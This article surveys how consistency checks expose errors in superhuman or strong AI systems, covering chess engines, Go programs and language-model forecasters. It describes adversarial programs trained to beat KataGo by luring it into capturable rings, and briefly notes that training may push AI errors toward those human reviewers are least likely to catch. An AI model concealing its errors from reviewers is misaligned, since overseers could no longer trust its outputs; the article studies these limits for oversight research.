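# How the remaining inconsistencies of stronger AI models are distributed

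## What a contradiction reveals, and three ways contradictions could be distributed

An AI model contradicts itself when it gives answers to related questions that cannot all be right. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, may answer yes when one user asks whether a drug is safe during pregnancy, and yes again when another asks whether the same drug is unsafe. More capable models do this less often, but nobody has settled where their remaining contradictions fall. They could be spread thinly across all subjects, or be concentrated in subjects where questions are hard or answers are difficult to check. They could also disappear while the mistakes behind them remain, because a model that makes the same mistake in every related answer does not contradict itself.

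The question matters because a contradiction is one of the few signs of error that people can see without knowing the right answer. Testers usually grade a model against the ground truth, the correct answer to a question whether or not anyone can find it. That works for school exams but not for a superhuman model, one that does better at a task than the people who would have to check its answers. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) calls the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors "scalable oversight". *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) warns that as tasks grow more complex, people may no longer be able to verify a model's output efficiently. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* gives the example of a model that writes millions of lines of code too complicated for people to parse.

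Individual decisions may be hard to judge even when their final outcome is clear. Anyone can see who won a game of chess, but no human player can overrule a superhuman engine's preference for one move over another. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes testing whether a model's decisions are consistent with one another, since nobody can test whether each one is correct.

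### How a consistency check works

A consistency check asks a model related questions and looks for answers that cannot all be right. Fluri and colleagues give it a general form. Suppose the questions x₁, …, xₙ have correct but unknown answers y₁, …, yₙ. The tester needs a relation P between the questions, which a person can confirm, and a relation Q between the answers, such that whenever the questions satisfy P, the correct answers must satisfy Q. The tester then checks whether the model's own answers satisfy Q. If they do not, the result is called a violation, and at least one of the model's answers must be wrong.

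A football team must get through the group stage to win the World Cup, so its chance of winning the cup cannot exceed its chance of getting through the group. Suppose that, before the 2026 tournament, a model gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group. At least one of the two forecasts is wrong, and a person can see this without knowing anything about football. But the contradiction alone doesn't show whether the first number is too high, the second is too low, or both are wrong.

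The idea is older than language models. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) worked with a program that sorts noun phrases into categories such as "city" and "animal". Nothing is both, so if two components of the program give a phrase those two labels, at least one is wrong. The researchers used constraints like this one, and how often the components agreed, to estimate each component's accuracy to within a few percentage points without any labelled answers. The estimates rest on the assumption that most components do better than chance. Without logical constraints, this assumption is needed to rule out an alternative that fits the data equally well, in which every estimated answer is flipped and every error rate is replaced by its opposite (10% becomes 90%).

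Passing a check is much weaker evidence than failing one. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, point out that a system answering questions with three possible labels could always give each label a probability of one third and its negation two thirds. It would pass all their checks but give the user no information. Passing one check also doesn't imply passing another. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5 for the chances of various results in the 2020 US presidential election. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite summed to one almost perfectly, but it sometimes broke the rules for combined events, for instance by rating two results together as more probable than one of them alone.

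### From errors to contradictions

A yes/no question and its negation, asked separately, are the simplest case for working out how many contradictions a given number of errors should produce. An example is "Is this contract valid?" and "Is this contract invalid?" Let p be the probability that the model gets a given version wrong. Let ρ (rho) be the error correlation, which measures how strongly an error on one version goes with an error on the other. It is 0 when the two errors are independent and 1 when the model always gets both versions right or both wrong.

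Exactly one of the two correct answers is yes, so a model that gets both questions right answers yes once and no once. A model that gets both wrong does the same with the answers swapped, so it also passes. A model fails the check only when it gets one question right and the other wrong, which produces two yeses or two noes.

The probability of two wrong answers is p² + ρp(1 − p), which follows from the definition of correlation. The probability of exactly one wrong answer is 2p minus twice that amount:

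violation rate = 2p − 2[p² + ρp(1 − p)] = 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, an earlier paper with the same main title, Platanios, Blum and Mitchell derived the underlying relation for two classifiers that judge the same item. Here two versions of a question take the place of two classifiers. They also found that three or more classifiers that err independently and do better than chance give enough equations to solve for every error rate. But if errors can depend on each other, there are more unknowns than equations, and infinitely many combinations of error rates fit the same agreement rates.

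Very different error rates can produce the same rate of violations. Suppose a tester finds violations in 3.2% of pairs. If errors are independent (ρ = 0), the model is wrong about 1.6% of the time. But a model that is wrong 20% of the time with ρ = 0.9 would produce the same result, since 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.032. Out of 1,000 pairs, this second model gets exactly one answer wrong in 32 and both wrong in 184. That makes 400 wrong answers, of which the check catches 32.

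The violation rate does set a minimum for the error rate. Each violating pair contains exactly one wrong answer, so the error rate over all answers is at least half the violation rate, whatever the value of ρ. Li and colleagues put 480 such pairs to Qwen3.8-27B, a language model that anyone can download, and read its answers from the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word. It gave the higher probability to "no" on both questions in 196 pairs and to "yes" on both in 4, so at least 200 of its 960 answers, or 21%, were wrong. The violation rate does not give a useful upper bound, since a rate of 3.2% is compatible with any error rate from 1.6% to 98.4%.

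### Three patterns with the same average

The formula has two quantities that can change as models improve, and this gives three ways for the violation rate to fall.

In the pattern called thinning here, p falls at a similar rate in every subject, so contradictions become rarer everywhere and each one that remains is an isolated slip. In clustering, p falls in most subjects but stays high in some, and the remaining contradictions are concentrated there. In repetition, ρ approaches 1. The model applies one view to every version of a question, so contradictions vanish but errors remain.

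The table gives an invented example of each, for 1,000 pairs of questions.

| Pattern | Error rate | Error correlation | Violations | Pairs with both answers wrong | Wrong answers out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinning | 1.6% on all questions | 0 | 32 | fewer than 1 | about 33 |
| Clustering | 20% on a tenth of the questions, 0% on the rest | 0 within that tenth | 32 | 4 | 40 |
| Repetition | 20% on all questions | 0.9 | 32 | 184 | 400 |

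All three models have the same average consistency score. Splitting the score by subject would reveal the clustering, because all 32 violations would be in one tenth of the questions. It would not distinguish thinning from repetition, because both give 3.2% in every subject. To tell those two apart, a tester needs some questions whose answers are known. The split by subject can also mislead. If errors are independent, a subject in which a model is wrong 95% of the time looks as consistent as one in which it is wrong 5% of the time, because p(1 − p) is the same for both.

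Something close to repetition is common. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions with known answers. The study altered each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, translating it or reordering the options, and scored how well the answers to the altered versions agreed. Of 2,014 wrong results, 1,213 (60%) had an agreement score of at least 0.8 out of 1. In 77.7% of those 1,213, the model gave the identical wrong answer to every version. The average alone would have looked reassuring, since 84.5% of all results were both consistent and right. Agreement was still informative, because results scoring below 0.8 were wrong about 34% of the time, against 6% for the rest. But most results scored at least 0.8, including most of the wrong ones. Most of the alterations keep the question the same, so the study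 measures something closely related to ρ for a question and its negation, but not the same quantity.

Training could also push models towards repetition, although this is a prediction about incentives rather than a measurement. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), optimising AI agents concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Contradictions are comparatively easy to catch. If developers train them away without correcting the beliefs behind them, ρ rises and p stays the same.

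*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, where human forecasters typically show 0.1 to 0.3. These figures do not measure shared misconceptions alone, because part of any forecasting error comes from the unpredictability of the event itself, which affects all forecasters. They also do not measure ρ for one model answering two versions of a question. However, two answers from one model share all their training, so they are unlikely to be much more independent than answers from different companies' models.

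### What difficulty alone would produce

Models make more errors on hard questions than on easy ones. Difficulty alone should therefore produce some clustering and some error correlation in any model.

Engineers of safety-critical software met this problem decades ago. They had separate teams write the same program, in the hope that the versions would fail independently and cover for each other. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, recount an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 separately written versions ran on a million test cases. Versions failed together far more often than independence allowed. A model by Eckhardt and Lee explains how this can happen without any contact between the teams. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of input x, meaning the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it. On any one input two programs fail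 independently, with joint probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

(average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

and the variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others. In the small example that Littlewood and colleagues work through, one program fails on 0.58% of demands. Independence would put joint failures at about 0.003%. The true figure is 0.37%, roughly a hundred times higher, and difficulty accounts for all of it.

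The same arithmetic applies to two versions of a question. In the clustering row of the table, errors are independent within the hard tenth of questions, but the error correlation ρ across all questions is 0.18. A positive ρ alone therefore does not establish repetition.

Zhang and colleagues found 282 items that both of their models got wrong, when about 45 would be expected if the models failed independently, and they concluded that the failures are linked. They are, but the count would also rise if some items were harder than others, and a comparison with independence cannot show how much of the excess this explains. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) addresses difficulty more directly. It reports that the errors of different models grow more alike as the models become more capable, and that similarity is only slightly greater on harder questions, which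 makes difficulty an unlikely explanation for the trend.

A blind spot is a class of questions that a model gets wrong far more often than its general performance suggests. Establishing one requires showing that contradictions are more common in that class than on equally hard questions outside it, or that they persist in one subject while the model improves on comparable questions in others. A higher rate of contradictions on hard questions is not sufficient evidence.

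In Li and colleagues' results, one model fits the difficulty baseline and another does not. They measured how far a model's probabilities for a statement and its negation were from summing to one. For Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, the average gap was 0.142 where the model was least confident and 0.018 where it was most confident. The difficulty baseline predicts this drop if low confidence marks hard questions. For Qwen3.8-27B, the gap barely dropped, from 0.296 at low confidence to 0.272 at high confidence. The two models largely agreed on which labels were likely (a correlation of 0.87), but the sizes of their gaps were only weakly correlated (0.18). If the same questions were hard for both models, the gaps would have been more strongly correlated. The sample was small, at 160 items, and Qwen ran with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

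### Repeated attempts and related questions

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question asked twice can get two different answers. This variation is distinct from a contradiction between answers to related questions, and each can occur without the other. With the randomness removed, a model gives the same answer every time it is asked the same question, but it may still answer yes to both a claim and its negation. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) explains why this is possible. Separate requests to a model create separate contexts, and probability theory does not require answers from different contexts to agree. A model's answers may also vary between attempts even when their averages are perfectly consistent with each other.

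Testers can estimate how much of a violation comes from random variation in a model's answers. Fluri and colleagues asked a model the same forecasting question four times, instead of four paraphrases of it, and found that randomness explained less than 20% of the large violations. Li and colleagues asked Jev every question twice and calculated that a perfectly coherent system with the same random variation would show a violation of 0.013. Jev's violation was 0.064, about five times as large.

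Wording is harder to rule out. When Li and colleagues expressed the same statement once as "not X" and once as "either Y or Z", Jev's answers differed by 0.060 on average, nearly as much as the violation itself. Some of that difference may be rewording noise, which is variation caused by changes in wording that averages out over many phrasings. Persistent inconsistency is what remains after averaging, so measuring it takes many phrasings of each question.

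Error-incoherence is the share of a model's total error that comes from variation between attempts rather than from its average answer. It does not measure contradictions between answers to different questions. A model that gives the same wrong answers on every attempt has an error-incoherence of zero, even if those answers contradict one another.

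## Chess and Go programs that already outplay people

In chess and Go, programs overtook the best human players years ago. Testers can switch off nearly all the random variation between attempts, so chance does not explain a contradiction. Fluri and colleagues ran their consistency checks on Leela Chess Zero, a free chess engine that combines a neural network that rates single positions with a search through possible continuations. Leela's evaluation is the expected result of the game, from −1 for a certain loss through 0 for a draw to 1 for a certain win. It plays better the more positions, or "nodes", it searches. The standard setting in these tests was 400 nodes, which is enough for superhuman play.

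### Four checks on a chess engine

When a chess player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change who should win, so the evaluations before and after this forced move should match. The recommended-move check applies the same test to the move Leela rates best, since the evaluation already assumes best play. Position mirroring swaps White's and Black's set-ups and whose turn it is. Board transformations rotate or reflect the board, which preserves who should win only if there are no pawns (they move in one direction) and no castling rights.

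For three of the checks, Fluri and colleagues used 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games. The board-transformation check requires positions without pawns, which are rare in such games, so they generated 200,000 artificial ones with eight pieces each. They applied seven rotations and reflections to each board and recorded the largest difference in evaluation. The table shows how often evaluations that should match differed by more than a given amount.

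| Check | Positions | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | < 0.01% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | < 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | < 0.01% | < 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | < 0.01% | 0% | 0% |

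Small discrepancies are common, but large ones are very rare. The evaluations of only 0.09% of the transformed boards, about 180, differ by more than 0.5, a quarter of the scale. These rare failures can be severe. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's winning chances at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate was 0%, because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

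Board transformations fail most often, but this does not establish a blind spot for pawnless boards, because the boards are artificial and taking the largest of several differences raises the rate. The table sorts violations by size, and Fluri and colleagues do not report whether failures are concentrated in particular kinds of position, such as those with an exposed king. They released every position with its scores, so other researchers could check.

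### How violations fall with more search

Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move check with searches of different sizes.

| Search nodes | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% | < 0.01% |

Increasing the search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 nodes, reduced violations by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold. At every threshold, violations plotted against nodes on log-log axes form nearly a straight line, so the violation rate roughly follows a power law, proportional to n^(−a), where n is the number of nodes. Solving 8^a = 3 and 8^a = 6.6 gives exponents of about 0.53 and 0.91. At those rates, cutting violations tenfold takes between 13 and 80 times as much search.

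Large violations shrink faster than small ones. The exponent is 0.53 for differences above 0.05, about 0.8 for those above 0.1 and about 0.9 for those above 0.25. The last two exponents may not really differ, because 0.03% of the sample is only about 120 positions. One reason the smallest violations decline slowly may be that some discrepancies in the first column are not errors. A game's result becomes more certain as it progresses, so even a perfect evaluation can shift by roughly 1/N after a good move, where N is the number of half-moves left (a half-move is one player's turn). With 20 half-moves left, that is 0.05.

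The steady fall at every threshold is what we would expect from thinning. If search never helped with some group of positions, the line would eventually flatten, and it shows no sign of flattening up to 3,200 nodes. But the sample could not reveal a small group, because a type of position that occurs once in 100,000 would account for only about four of the 400,000 boards.

Tests of another engine, Stockfish, provide some evidence that the violations remaining after deeper searches are concentrated in positions unlike those of ordinary play. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025), Martin, Khelladi and colleagues repeated symmetry tests that Méndez and colleagues had run with a search only 10 half-moves deep. The original positions included random boards, endgames and checkmate puzzles. Searching 15 or 20 half-moves deep did not remove the violations in these positions,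 and some kinds became more common. On 21,000 positions from real games, a depth of 20 nearly eliminated violations, except for small differences in evaluation.

Martin and colleagues traced most of the discrepancies to the order in which Stockfish lists legal moves. Reflecting the board changes that order, so a search that stops early covers different lines of play. In a sample of 200 realistic positions, they always found a search depth beyond which the discrepancies disappeared. They therefore regard these violations as a side effect of unfinished search, not a bug. The evaluations still contradict each other, but the cause is closer to the noise from rewording a question than to a misunderstanding of chess.

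### Searching for failures on purpose

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare failures, so Fluri and colleagues tried a genetic algorithm. It starts with random boards, keeps those with the largest violations, swaps pieces between them and makes small random changes. They used it to search for boards that Leela evaluated differently after a 180° rotation. With Leela at 1,600 nodes and 50,000 boards per run, the algorithm found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. The advantage was limited to large violations. The share of boards with differences above 0.5 rose from 0.05% to between 0.2% and 0.5%, while the share with differences above 0.05 fell from 15% to about 9%.

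The algorithm's success is evidence that failures cluster on a small scale. If they were scattered at random, a slightly altered copy of a board that produced a failure would be no more likely to produce one than a new random board. However, part of the gain may be repetition, because some of the algorithm's changes only rotate or flip a board, which can produce the same failure again.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, ran a similar search on Go programs. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The researchers added one or two stones to boards from real games, in places where they could not affect the result. They confirmed with a long search by KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, that each altered board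 was worth about the same as the original. They looked for altered boards on which the program under test made a losing move that it had avoided on the original.

KataGo's network made such a mistake in all 19 test games without search, and in 13 of them with a search of 50 positions per move. A game counts if it contains even one bad board. KataGo evaluated about 90,000 boards per game on average, so the failures are rare among boards but present in most games, which resembles thinning more than clustering. Search also made the mistakes harder to recognise. Human amateurs could confirm all the sampled errors of programs playing without search, but only 70% of those made with it.

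### Strength and consistency

More search makes Leela both stronger and more consistent, but programs of similar strength can differ in consistency. Fluri and colleagues tested two versions of Stockfish, one that evaluates positions with a neural network and an older one that uses rules written by chess experts. They adjusted the amount of search until each version was about as strong as Leela, which took 81,000 nodes for the neural version and 4.1 million for the older one. The older version was then more consistent on most measures. Its evaluation changed by more than 0.25 after a recommended move in 1.6% of positions, compared with 5.1% for the neural version.

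The extra search seems to explain this. When it searched only 81,000 nodes, the older version was no more consistent than the neural version on most checks, and far less consistent under board transformations. Comparing either version directly with Leela is harder because Stockfish scores any large enough advantage as a certain win, which inflates the differences.

Lan and colleagues found a similar mismatch in Go. KataGo beats another program, Leela Zero, in more than 99% of games, yet adding meaningless stones to the board distorted KataGo's estimates of who was winning more easily than Leela Zero's. KataGo's choice of moves, however, was more robust than Leela Zero's.

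Accuracy and consistency are more closely related among language models, which judge chess positions much less accurately than engines do. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested six models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On four kinds of altered or rewritten position, the models ranked in the same order for consistency as for accuracy, except that the top two swapped places. But all six failed when the researchers rotated pawnless boards. No model scored the original and rotated boards within three pawns' worth of each other in more than 10.6% of pairs, and the models often rejected the rotated boards as illegal. Average scores hid most of this failure because they included only pairs in which a model gave both boards an ordinary score, which one model did for just 32 of 500 pairs.

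### The ring weakness in Go

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found a much more concentrated failure in KataGo. They trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker had access to the output of KataGo's network for any position, but not to the network's internal settings. With about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, it learned to win 97% of its games. KataGo was searching 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make it much stronger than any human.

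The attacker plays Go poorly, and human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones, which the attacker then surrounds and captures. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

This failure counts as a blind spot because difficulty does not explain it. KataGo misplays ring positions that people find easy, yet it handles fights that people find far harder. The trick is also simple enough that a Go expert on the research team learned it by studying the attacker's games, then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without computer help.

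More search reduces this weakness much less than it reduces Leela's contradictions. The attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour. A power law fitted to the two win rates has an exponent of about 0.04, compared with 0.5 to 0.9 for Leela's violations. Win rates and violation rates are different quantities, and the 72% comes from only 50 games, but the exponents differ by more than a factor of ten.

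The likely cause is that KataGo learns mainly by playing against itself, and such rings rarely arise in those games. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from ring positions, and the original attacker soon lost nearly every game. After further training, the attacker became effective again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested later versions of KataGo and two repairs that were more ambitious. The table gives the results of attacks that use rings.

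| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows do not show a steady trend, since the attackers and the amount of search differ from row to row. For example, *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the attacker won only 27% of its games against the December 2023 version at 65,536 positions per move.

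The nine-round repair gave KataGo partial protection. Tseng and colleagues alternately trained an attacker to beat KataGo and KataGo to beat the attacker. The final version of KataGo beat all the earlier attackers but still often lost to the newest one. They also trained a separate attacker from an early starting point, which won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move but only 4% when it searched 4,096.

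The other attempted repair was to change the type of network, which tested an explanation from KataGo's developer. KataGo's network is convolutional, meaning that it combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board step by step, and it might assess whether a group is safe using a local rule that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program on a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached roughly the level of top human players but had the same weakness, so convolution alone is not the cause.

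Defending against a known attack was easy, but the defences failed against new rings with differences in size, location or the stones inside them that people barely notice. Tseng and colleagues also found a separate weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones because it fails to account for a rule against repeating a board position. That attack won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but extra search works better against it than against ring attacks.

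KataGo's training has continued since these tests, so its current networks may be harder to beat. The notes for its May 2026 release, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, list experimental support for training transformers but no fix for the ring weakness.

### Why a symmetry check would probably have missed it

A ring of stones is still a ring when the board is rotated. If KataGo wrongly judges the ring to be safe, it will probably make the same mistake on the rotated board, and the two evaluations will agree. In the violation formula, the error rate p is high on these positions, but the error correlation ρ is close to 1, so there are almost no violations. A symmetry check therefore mostly misses this weakness, even though it is concentrated in one kind of position.

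Comparing a program's results for a board and its rotated copy is even less useful with KataGo. According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo by default averages its network's move preferences over the symmetries of the board. A program that averages over all eight orientations gives a board and its rotated copy the same result. This removes the kind of contradiction that Fluri and colleagues found in Leela under rotation, but not the mistakes that the network makes in every orientation.

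Comparing KataGo with other Go programs would also be unreliable, because several of them share the weakness. Without further training, Wang and colleagues' attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but they still indicate a weakness because the attacker loses to amateurs in ordinary play. People have since used ring attacks to beat other leading programs.

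The recommended-move check is more promising. An evaluation that assumes best play already accounts for the opponent's strongest reply, so no move by the opponent should lower it. KataGo's own best move should leave it unchanged. If KataGo's estimated chance of winning falls from 99% to almost zero while it follows its own recommendations, at least one of its evaluations along the way was badly wrong. Such collapses occur in the games KataGo has lost.

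But the check works only on positions that somebody thinks to test, and ordinary games would rarely contain a ring of stones. Go players, including professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before their attacking program found it.

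## Forecasts whose answers arrive later

Testers cannot look up the true value of a chess position, but they eventually learn the answer to a forecasting question. If a model gives a party a 60% chance of winning next year's election, researchers can check now whether that forecast fits the model's other forecasts, then score it after the election. They can therefore test whether the contradictions they find beforehand correlate with the errors they find afterwards.

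Researchers usually score forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Even a perfect forecaster scores above zero, because some events are unpredictable.

Forecasts can be slightly or badly off, so the violation formula for yes/no answers needs a small change. When a model forecasts both a question and its negation, subtracting the second forecast from 1 gives another probability for the original question. If both probabilities typically miss the correct one by e, and ρ measures how closely the two misses match, the average squared gap between the probabilities is 2e²(1 − ρ), which is again zero when ρ is 1.

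### Uneven progress from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues put the same forecasting questions to two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and the stronger GPT-4. Both are now out of date, but the comparison shows how contradictions changed from one generation to the next. The negation check used 175 pairs of questions, and the paraphrase check used 104 questions in four wordings each. The monotonicity check used forecasts for five years of 50 quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest.

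The last check, on 51 sets of four questions, used Bayes' rule:

P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A)

The probability that A and B both happen equals P(A) × P(B given A), and it also equals P(B) × P(A given B). Suppose a model gives a party a 50% chance of winning the presidency and a 40% chance of winning the popular vote. It also gives the party a 60% chance of winning the popular vote if it wins the presidency, and a 95% chance of winning the presidency if it wins the popular vote. These forecasts imply two different probabilities of winning both, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38.

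Each check gives a score from 0 to 1, and Fluri and colleagues called a violation strong if it scored above 0.2.

| Check | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 | Reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 4.8 |
| Monotonicity | 42.0% | 16.0% | 2.6 |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% | 2.5 |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 1.2 |

The last column shows that the reduction in contradictions depended on the kind of inference. For Bayes' rule, the reduction may not be real. The two percentages for Bayes' rule amount to 35 and 30 of the 51 sets, and when the models chose their words more randomly, GPT-4 contradicted itself more often than GPT-3.5-turbo, at 74.5% against 64.7%.

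Two features of the test exaggerate the contrast between negation and Bayes' rule. GPT-3.5-turbo often overlooked the word "not" or gave the probability of the original event, and GPT-4 did not, so part of the improvement on negation comes from reading the question correctly. The Bayes score is also a square root, which makes its threshold stricter. The two routes in the example differ by only 0.08, but that scores 0.28 and counts as a strong inconsistency. Average scores do not depend on the threshold, but they also fell unevenly, by a factor of 3.4 for negation and 1.1 for Bayes' rule.

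Chance explains under a fifth of GPT-3.5-turbo's strong paraphrase violations, since repeating one wording four times produced them for only 6% of questions.

### Contradictions as guaranteed losses

Scores for different checks were hard to compare because each had its own formula. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) replaced them with a common measure, the arbitrage metric. If a forecaster had to offer bets at prices equal to its probabilities, and those prices conflicted, a trader could make a profit whatever happened. The metric is the largest profit the trader could guarantee.

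To keep this profit finite, the imaginary market changes its prices as the trader bets. Moving the price of an event from p₀ to p₁ earns the trader log p₁ − log p₀ if the event happens and log(1 − p₁) − log(1 − p₀) if it does not. For a question x and its negation, with F standing for the forecast, the guaranteed profit works out as

V = −2 log[ √(F(x)(1 − F(not x))) + √((1 − F(x))F(not x)) ]

If the forecasts are 0.5 and 0.6, which sum to 1.1, the trader pushes the two prices down to about 0.45 and 0.55. Whichever event happens, the trader loses on one bet and gains slightly more on the other, for a net profit of about 0.01. Paleka and colleagues used 0.01 as the threshold for a violation. The metric penalises conflicts near certainty more heavily. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 sum to 0.9, which is also 0.1 away from one, but they score about 0.057.

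The researchers applied ten checks to two sets of questions with known outcomes. One set came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and a language model wrote the other from news articles. The table gives the correlation between each check's violations and the Brier score across forecasters. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The table also gives violation rates for o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. In each pair of numbers, the first is for the forecasting sites and the second is for the news questions.

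| Check | What the forecasts must satisfy | Correlation with Brier score | o1-mini violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 0.60 / −0.36 | 58% / 52% |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(Q) if P and Q mean the same | 0.57 / 0.13 | 56% / 53% |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q) if P implies Q | 0.51 / 0.21 | 27% / 18% |
| And-or | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | 0.20 / 0.02 | 65% / 57% |
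| And | F(P and Q) is no more than F(P) or F(Q), and no less than F(P) + F(Q) − 1 | 0.68 / 0.54 | 24% / 23% |
| Or | F(P or Q) is no less than F(P) or F(Q), and no more than their sum | 0.14 / −0.24 | 48% / 48% |
| But | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q but not P) | 0.20 / 0.63 | 60% / 63% |
| Conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | 0.92 / 0.71 | 41% / 66% |
| Double conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) × F(R given P and Q) = F(P and Q and R) | 0.78 / 0.75 | 30% / 54% |
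| Expected evidence | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × F(not Q) | 0.20 / −0.11 | 47% / 45% |

The differences between o1-mini's failure rates do not show that it has a blind spot for any kind of inference. The "Consequence" and "and" checks only require forecasts to stay within a range, so even careless forecasts often pass, while a check that requires equality fails whenever the forecasts differ enough. The results also do not necessarily mean that o1-mini was less consistent than GPT-4. A gap of 0.1 between mid-range forecasts is enough to fail here, whereas Fluri and colleagues required a gap twice as large and used the median of several answers.

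Only the "and", conditional and double conditional checks have correlations above 0.5 on both sets. Bayes' rule follows from applying the conditional check in both directions. The correlations are based on at most 14 forecasters, so any below about 0.53, including all the negative ones, could easily be chance.

Better models may be both more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues compared the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, and found correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. Violations averaged over all ten checks correlated only slightly more strongly with the Brier scores, at 0.62 and 0.49. These correlations compare whole forecasters, so they cannot show whether a given model's contradictions fall on the questions it gets wrong, which someone looking for its errors would need to know. The researchers released every forecast, so others could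 check this for the questions with known outcomes.

### Repairs that do not carry over

If contradictions reveal errors, removing them might make forecasts more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with ArbitrageForecaster, a program that takes a question, generates a related one, such as its negation, and puts each to a language model separately. It then calculates the consistent prices the imaginary trader would move the two forecasts to, and returns the price for the original question. If the model gave 0.5 for a question and 0.6 for its negation, the program would return about 0.45.

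Forecasts can remain inconsistent after one round. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of that paraphrase. The program answers the original question with about 0.55, by combining the first two forecasts, and the first paraphrase with about 0.65, by combining the last two. These answers still differ, so the program can run again on its own output. Four rounds with all ten checks would take millions of model calls per question, so the researchers tried only three checks, using OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini. The table shows violation rates and Brier scores on the news questions after four rounds.

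| Check used for repair | Negation | Paraphrase | And | Conditional | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 27% | 20% | 88% | 0.185 |
| Negation | 9% | 17% | 65% | 96% | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 44% | 3% | 12% | 95% | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 6% | 2% | 39% | 98% | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 53% | 18% | 5% | 87% | 0.173 |

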